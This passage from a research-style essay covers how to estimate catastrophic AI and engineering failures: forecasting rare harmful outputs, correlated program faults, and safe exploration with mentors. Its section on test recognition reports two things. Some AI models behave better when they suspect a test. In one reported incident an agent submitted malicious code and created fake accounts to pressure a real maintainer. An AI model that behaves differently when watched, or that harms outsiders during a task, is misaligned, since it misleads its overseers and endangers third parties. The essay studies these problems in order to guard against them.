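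Their most useful result came from changing the definition of failure after generating the stories. They lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as toxic and used the same stories to estimate the new, higher probability. Two methods that had targeted the original definition, including the one from Angell and colleagues, underestimated this probability by about 60%. Weighted ensembles guided by activations were within about 2%. The difference is too large to be due to sampling chance, since the reference runs contained about 300 stories that met the wider definition.

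A search that concentrates on one kind of disaster may produce few examples of a slightly different one. People who don't yet know every form a catastrophe could take therefore have a reason to use a less efficient method that samples more widely.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Developers also want to know how a model will behave after release, when it will receive far more queries than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tried to predict the most dangerous query in a large deployment from a small test in which nothing had gone wrong.

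They measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful output, instead of only recording whether it did so in a single try. If one query had a 1 in 1,000 chance and another a 1 in a billion chance, a single try of each would almost certainly get harmless answers, but the probabilities would show which query was more likely to cause harm.

The highest probability rises as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow a regular pattern, which extreme value theory predicts if the probabilities have an exponential tail on a suitably transformed scale. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its former size, and the pattern implies that it will do so again with every tenfold increase in queries:

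| Number of queries | Highest probability of a harmful output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 2,400 |

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a test of 100 to 1,000 queries. In their main experiments, the queries asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

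Across all test sizes and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was equivalent to a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

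Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues instead used their own estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the highest probabilities among the rest. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the remaining requests were probably variants of ones they had already tested.

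Jones and colleagues assumed that deployment queries resemble test queries and did not study what happens when they differ. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The forecasts also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but the most dangerous kind of query might make up only 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 99% chance of containing none, while a billion queries would contain about 10,000.

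Deliberate searches have different weaknesses from statistical estimates. A search can find a failure too rare to happen in practice, or miss a common one by looking at the wrong kind of input. A developer who uses both methods has some protection if the assumptions behind one of them fail.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

A protector may have to test its own plans. A government may be unwilling to show its war plans to outsiders, and an AI system that has to act within seconds cannot wait for human review. The protector can search its plans for failures itself or have a copy of itself do so, but the tester may then overlook the same dangers as the planner.

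The experiment on 27 versions of one program shows that people working separately can still overlook the same things. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each student worked separately to write a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

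Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already been tested several million times. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. But on some inputs, as many as eight failed together.

Butler and Finelli (1991) report in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently at that rate, the chance of seeing eight fail together at least once in a million tests would have been about 1 in 8 trillion. Supporters of using several versions criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misrepresenting it. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments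 confirmed the result.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that people therefore make the same mistakes there even if they never meet. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Some engineers had proposed testing software with little effort by running two versions of a program and accepting any answer on which both agreed. This cannot detect a mistake that both versions make. Knight and Leveson could detect the joint failures because they had a separate reference program, and they acknowledged that even this program might share an undetected fault with all the others.

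Suppose 1% of a protector's plans contain a fatal flaw, and its tester catches 90% of the flaws in other people's plans. If the tester did equally well on the protector's own plans, a plan that passed would have about a 0.1% chance of being flawed. But a tester that reasons like the protector might catch only 10% of the flaws the protector overlooked. A plan that passed would then have about a 0.9% chance of being flawed, barely below the original 1%. The tester's record on other people's plans would not reveal this weakness.

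### When a model recognises a test

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that AI models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed to check whether AI systems reliably follow their intended goals. The researchers gave four leading models work as coding assistants in an AI company, checked whether any would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage.

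How reassuring such a result is depends partly on how often the models recognised the tests. Suppose a model recognises a share r of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other tests provide evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use. After n tests without misbehaviour, the rule of three therefore gives an upper bound of

3 / ((1 − r)n)

If a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise can be used to bound its failure rate elsewhere. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 0.3% if the model recognises none of them, 3% if it recognises 90%, and 30% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises them all, there is no useful bound. Testers seldom know what share the model recognises, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. The share may also be highest in the tests that matter most, since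 a staged chance to cause a catastrophe is likely to look artificial.

A failure during a test is easier to interpret. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test had begun acting against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

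AISI says no harm resulted. The incident showed that a leading model could behave this way, but not how often it would with its filters switched on. It also showed that searching for failures can put outsiders at risk if the test environment is not sealed.

In a follow-up study published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make attacks less frequent, which counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary. The result does not rule the idea out, since the model may not have believed what it was told.

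Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. The lower attack rate may mean that they are safer or that they have become better at recognising tests. Looking only at runs in which a model did not mention a test would help a little, but those runs would still include any in which the model recognised the test without saying so.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way to investigate models that behave well only during tests. Testers would define an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output across it. If they based the estimate on the model's activations, they would not need to find or convincingly imitate the input that triggers the behaviour. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not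 meet it by accident. So far, researchers have tested this kind of estimate only on individual word fragments in very small models.

### How to make self-testing stronger

Speed is an advantage of self-testing. In the humanoid experiment, a random search took an average of 77 hours to find a fall, while the guided search took about 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor. A protector that can test a plan this quickly can reject and revise many versions before acting on any.

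A protector can also cover cases that an outsider could not. It has records of its own earlier mistakes, which Uesato and colleagues used to train their predictor. An AI developer also has access to its model's activations, which Angell and colleagues needed to build the unsafe version. Uesato and colleagues recommend running random tests alongside the guided ones. This at most doubles the work, and if the random tests find several failures, testers can base the estimate on those tests in case the predictor has missed something.

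On each of the million tests, at most eight of the students' 27 programs failed. Comparing all 27 would therefore have revealed every failure, although comparing only two or three could have missed some. Writing so many versions used to be too expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with it now that language models can write programs cheaply. Versions from one model may share more mistakes than versions from 27 students, so a protector would do better to use testers with different training, information and methods than to add more copies of the same one.

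The unsafe versions that Angell and colleagues built have most of the original model's abilities but are more likely to do harm. They may therefore find a dangerous option that the original would rarely produce, but they cannot supply knowledge that the original never had. The method also relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a capable enough system could cause harm that the judge does not detect.

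A protector can partly measure how well its testers find flaws by having outsiders plant some in its plans without telling the testers where. If the testers found all 60 of 60 planted flaws, the rule of three would give a 95% confidence upper limit of about 5% on their chance of missing a flaw of that kind. They could still miss nearly every flaw of a kind the outsiders had not thought to plant.

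## Learning with help and small trials instead of free exploration

After searching its plans for flaws, a protector still has to act on one of them, and sometimes it can learn what a plan does only by trying it. Computer scientists call this the exploration problem. They have worked out when a learner can safely try things and what help it needs when it cannot.

Suppose a ferry company will cross a bay 10,000 times and can take either of two routes. The ferry arrives on time on 60% of crossings by the eastern route and 50% by the western one, but the company doesn't know this. It tries each route 500 times and then keeps to the one with the better record, which will be the eastern route more than 99.9% of the time. **Regret** is the payoff a learner loses compared with following the best policy from the start. Here it is about 50 punctual arrivals, less than 1% of the 6,000 expected if every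 crossing used the eastern route. If the company had more crossings to make, it could run a longer trial and still lose a smaller share. Researchers usually count a learner as successful if its regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

### Traps

Now suppose the company has only one ferry and a safe route that earns $1,000 a day. A new channel would earn $2,000 a day if it is clear, but it may contain a mine that would sink the ferry on its first crossing. The company cannot tell whether the channel is mined until the ferry enters it.

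| When the ferry first enters the channel | Regret over 10,000 days if the channel is clear | Regret if it contains a mine |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 | $10 million |
| Day 3,001 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Never | $10 million | 0 |

Under every plan, the two regrets add up to $10 million, so at least one is $5 million or more. Choosing the day at random does not help, because the average regrets still add up to $10 million.

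*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state like the sunken ferry a **trap** and gives a similar pair of environments, where every algorithm must do badly in at least one of the two. Most guarantees of low regret avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that something returns the learner to its starting point after each attempt. Others measure regret only from wherever the learner has ended up, so a company that has sunk its only ferry counts as doing as well as it can. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

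A learner could instead refuse to act in unfamiliar situations. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a learner that can either follow a policy known to work in familiar situations or abstain, which always gives a reward of zero and teaches nothing. The harm from acting has no upper limit, but it can grow only in proportion to how far a situation is from familiar ones. If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can bring its regret per step to zero.

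In this model, a learner that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret if the average distance from the familiar is infinite, as the average death toll was under Cirillo and Taleb's first curve for wars. When every situation is very far from the familiar, even a cautious learner has no safe place to begin exploring, and no algorithm can guarantee that its regret per step will approach zero.

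### An adviser who avoids traps

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand some of its decisions to an adviser. Suppose the ferry company can hire a pilot who knows the bay. The pilot never enters a mined channel, but uses a clear one on one day in ten. The company lets the pilot steer for up to 90 days. If the pilot uses the channel, the company knows it is clear and can use it from then on. Otherwise, the company keeps to the old route.

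If the channel has a mine, the company loses nothing. If the channel is clear, the company waits about ten days on average to see the pilot use it, and has a 1 in 13,000 chance of wrongly giving up after 90 days. Its expected regret is then about $10,000. Without a pilot, its expected regret would be at least $5 million in one of the two cases.

Kosoy's theorem extends this to any finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, if the list includes the true one and each environment has finitely many states and actions. The adviser must never enter a trap and, in every state, must have at least some minimum probability of taking the best long-term action. If the agent's time horizon then becomes 10,000 times longer, the upper bound on its regret per step falls to a tenth, and the number of decisions it delegates grows only about tenfold.

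The agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates to the adviser. The hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do in these cases, so the adviser's choices gradually eliminate the false ones, and the agent needs less and less help.

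The agent can eventually outperform its adviser, but the adviser must take the best action at least occasionally. If a pilot were too frightened ever to enter a clear channel, the company would wrongly conclude that the channel contained a mine. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the list of hypotheses grows. If the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, a list of 100 hypotheses would require a horizon of more than a trillion steps before the limit on regret became informative.

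### How often an agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that needs no list of possible environments. Each of its actions has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. The agent never observes these chances and can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. They define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

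They also assume that lessons carry over between similar situations, so that copying what the mentor did in another situation adds a risk at most proportional to the difference between the two. Even so, if the agent asks the mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would be perfectly safe.

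The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the right action in each one independent of the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 equal sections, each with one perfectly safe action and one dangerous one. The dangerous action carries a risk that rises from zero at the edge of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, or 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that acts a million times and asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It can only guess there, so it chooses the dangerous action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

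e^(−450,000/40,000) ≈ 1 in 77,000

Each mistake is tiny, but the agent makes so many that together they are almost certainly fatal.

This works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose instead that a surgeon removes every tumour above a certain size and leaves the rest. An agent that knows there is a cutoff, but not what it is, asks about tumours of 3 mm and 9 mm. If the surgeon would leave the smaller one and remove the larger, the agent also knows what to do with every tumour below 3 mm or above 9 mm. It only has to ask about sizes in between, and each answer narrows that range.

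Plaut and his co-authors prove that regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks can both approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It is enough for the class to have a finite VC dimension and for the situations not to be too concentrated on a few cases. The **VC dimension** is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every combination of answers. The class of rules like the surgeon's has VC dimension 1, because no rule in it removes the smaller of two tumours and leaves the larger. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must instead have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of its complexity.

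The algorithm favours policies that fit the mentor's answers so far. Before taking an action, it asks for help if the situation is unlike any in which it has seen the mentor take that action. Learning the mentor's policy makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake.

### Actions with lasting effects

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of situations. But an agent's actions can change the situations it faces later, as when a captain sinks a ferry. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap on the first day, the comparison includes the rewards it loses on every later day.

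The agent's regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help can still provably both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible states and no resets. For this result, the mentor's policy must again belong to a known, learnable class, and the likely consequences of copying the mentor must be similar in similar states.

The proof separates two sources of regret. The agent may act worse than the mentor would in the states it reaches, and it may reach worse states than the mentor would have. An agent with almost no regret in the catastrophe model has nearly the same chance as the mentor of reaching any given state, which limits the second source as well as the first. For example, if its total regret in that model is guaranteed to be at most 0.001 over 10,000 steps, it loses at most about 10 units of reward out of a possible 10,000.

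The agent may have to keep asking questions for a very long time. Halving the guaranteed limit on the share of steps at which it asks takes about 16 times as many steps if one number is enough to describe a state, and about four million times as many if the description needs ten. The agent must also recognise unfamiliar states perfectly, which no existing method can do.

### Avoiding everything unprecedented

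Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that avoids causing new kinds of event, even if its designers cannot describe the events they fear. The agent considers a countable set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' theorem. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches, say, 99%, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It asks a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

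The safety proof uses two worlds that have produced the same observations so far, the same construction that shows why estimators of unseen risks fail. Cohen and Hutter take the true model of the world and construct a second model that is identical until some event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before the event can favour the true model over the second, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering both. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

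If w is the prior probability of the true model, c is the twin's prior probability as a fraction of w, and β is the share of belief that the agent covers, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time on its own is at most

(1 − β) / (cw)

Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 1% and its twin is a tenth as likely. To keep the chance below 1%, the agent must cover 99.999% of its belief. Nobody knows c and w for a real catastrophe, so the designers cannot tell how pessimistic the agent needs to be. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first would help by raising the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

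Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they do not show how long either takes. In its general form, the agent needs far more computation than anyone could provide. It is also as reluctant to cause a new good event as a new bad one, because the proof applies to any event that a program can recognise within the limits set for the agent's models. For example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the first use of a new vaccine to its mentor.

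### Where the mentor's knowledge comes from

All these methods replace the agent's own trial and error with someone else's knowledge. A surgeon can teach a machine to operate safely partly because earlier surgeons lost patients and learned from it. Nobody can have learned about a terminal catastrophe this way, which was Bostrom's original objection to trial and error. A mentor may instead know from theory that an action is safe, as physicists now know that an atomic bomb cannot ignite the atmosphere, but the agent's safety then depends on the theory being correct.

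Low regret does not make an agent safe if its mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe on each step has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding one for 10,000 steps. An agent that matched this mentor exactly would have no regret but would almost certainly cause a catastrophe in that time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent.

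Cohen and Hutter point out a further danger when a mentor watches an agent and steps in to prevent mistakes. The mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one too complicated for the mentor to have stumbled into. An agent can therefore be safe copying a mentor but unsafe relying on that mentor to catch its mistakes.

Refusing to act can also be unsafe, although Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining never does harm. A protector may face a danger that grows while it waits. Suppose an existing threat has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. A new defence would remove the threat, but has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe itself. Going without the defence for six years carries a 5.9% risk, more than the 5% risk of using it at once. A delay can be worthwhile if researchers use it to find out whether the defence is safe, but it only adds to the risk if they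 learn nothing and then use the defence anyway.

### Confidence from small beginnings

People also become more careful after bad experiences they survive, such as serious food poisoning. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of learning. A protector without a mentor might try to learn this way by starting small and expanding only if nothing goes wrong.

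In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how quickly a fleet of self-driving vehicles could expand under such a policy. They used conservative Bayesian inference, so their figures are worst cases. Suppose engineers are 92% confident, before any driving, that a simple vehicle for use in a mine has no dangerous design faults. After any period without an accident, they can be at least 95% confident that the fleet will then complete five times as much driving without one.

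A growing fleet uses up this margin faster. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, giving 120 vehicle-months of experience. That record supports another 600 vehicle-months, a margin that would last ten years if the fleet stayed the same size. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the margin lasts about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the margin never falls below about 15 months. As long as no accidents occur, driving adds to the evidence and extends the margin.

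For more complicated vehicles, engineers cannot be so confident that there are no faults, but they may have good reason to think accidents are very rare. In another example, they are 80% confident that the accident rate is no higher than one in 100 million kilometres, and will accept a 10% risk of an accident during the trial. One month with one vehicle then justifies a month with three, and that justifies a month with nine. If the fleet stops growing there, its 13 vehicle-months of accident-free driving support a little over four more months.

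The result still depends heavily on the prior belief. To be 95% confident of no accidents over as much driving as they have already observed, the engineers must start out 82% confident that the vehicle has no dangerous faults. For a hundred times as much driving, they must start out almost 95% confident. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings do not change, and that early trips are representative of later ones. A single accident proves that the vehicle had a fault and reduces the engineers' confidence that it had none to zero.

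Engineers know least about the first trips. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) points out that the risk in early use comes mainly from the chance that the designers' safety claim is wrong, as it does in Ord's model-error formula. Proving an even lower failure rate with the same confidence would hardly reduce the risk. Use without failures reduces it, but slowly. An assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is within a claimed limit of 1 in 100,000, and who assumes the worst about the remaining 20%, needs 1,000 failure-free uses before accepting that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which careful safety claims turned out to be badly wrong.

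### When a small trial is informative

A small trial limits the damage only if the harm it can do is also small. A fault in one of five mine vehicles can kill a few people, but not everyone who might later work near such a vehicle. A small release of a contagious virus, however, can grow into a large outbreak. If the number of infections doubles every week, a release that starts with a hundredth as many infections reaches the same size about seven weeks later. Shortening the run of a particle collider would make a disaster that consumed the Earth less likely, but no smaller.

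The opposite problem arises when a danger appears only above some threshold. A lump of plutonium that is too small cannot sustain a nuclear chain reaction, so tests on many small lumps would all be safe and give no warning about a larger one. Counting explosions would not reveal the threshold, but someone who understands the physics can calculate it from measurements on small samples.

Warning signs also have to appear before the trial has grown much. Suppose a drug causes a fatal illness ten years after people take it, and the number of users doubles every year. By the time the first users fall ill, about a thousand times as many people will have taken the drug. The absence of illness during those ten years is no evidence that the drug is safe from this effect. To learn about the illness safely, the manufacturer would have to keep the number of users small for the full ten years or find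 an earlier sign of it.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the trial and prevent further harm once a warning sign appears. A company can park its vehicles, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread beyond the laboratory. Stopping early also leaves doubt about what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after a self-driving car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. To judge whether an accident would have followed, engineers have to simulate how the car and other drivers would have behaved. A protector who stops a trial just before a possible catastrophe has to do the same, with no past catastrophe to check the simulation against.
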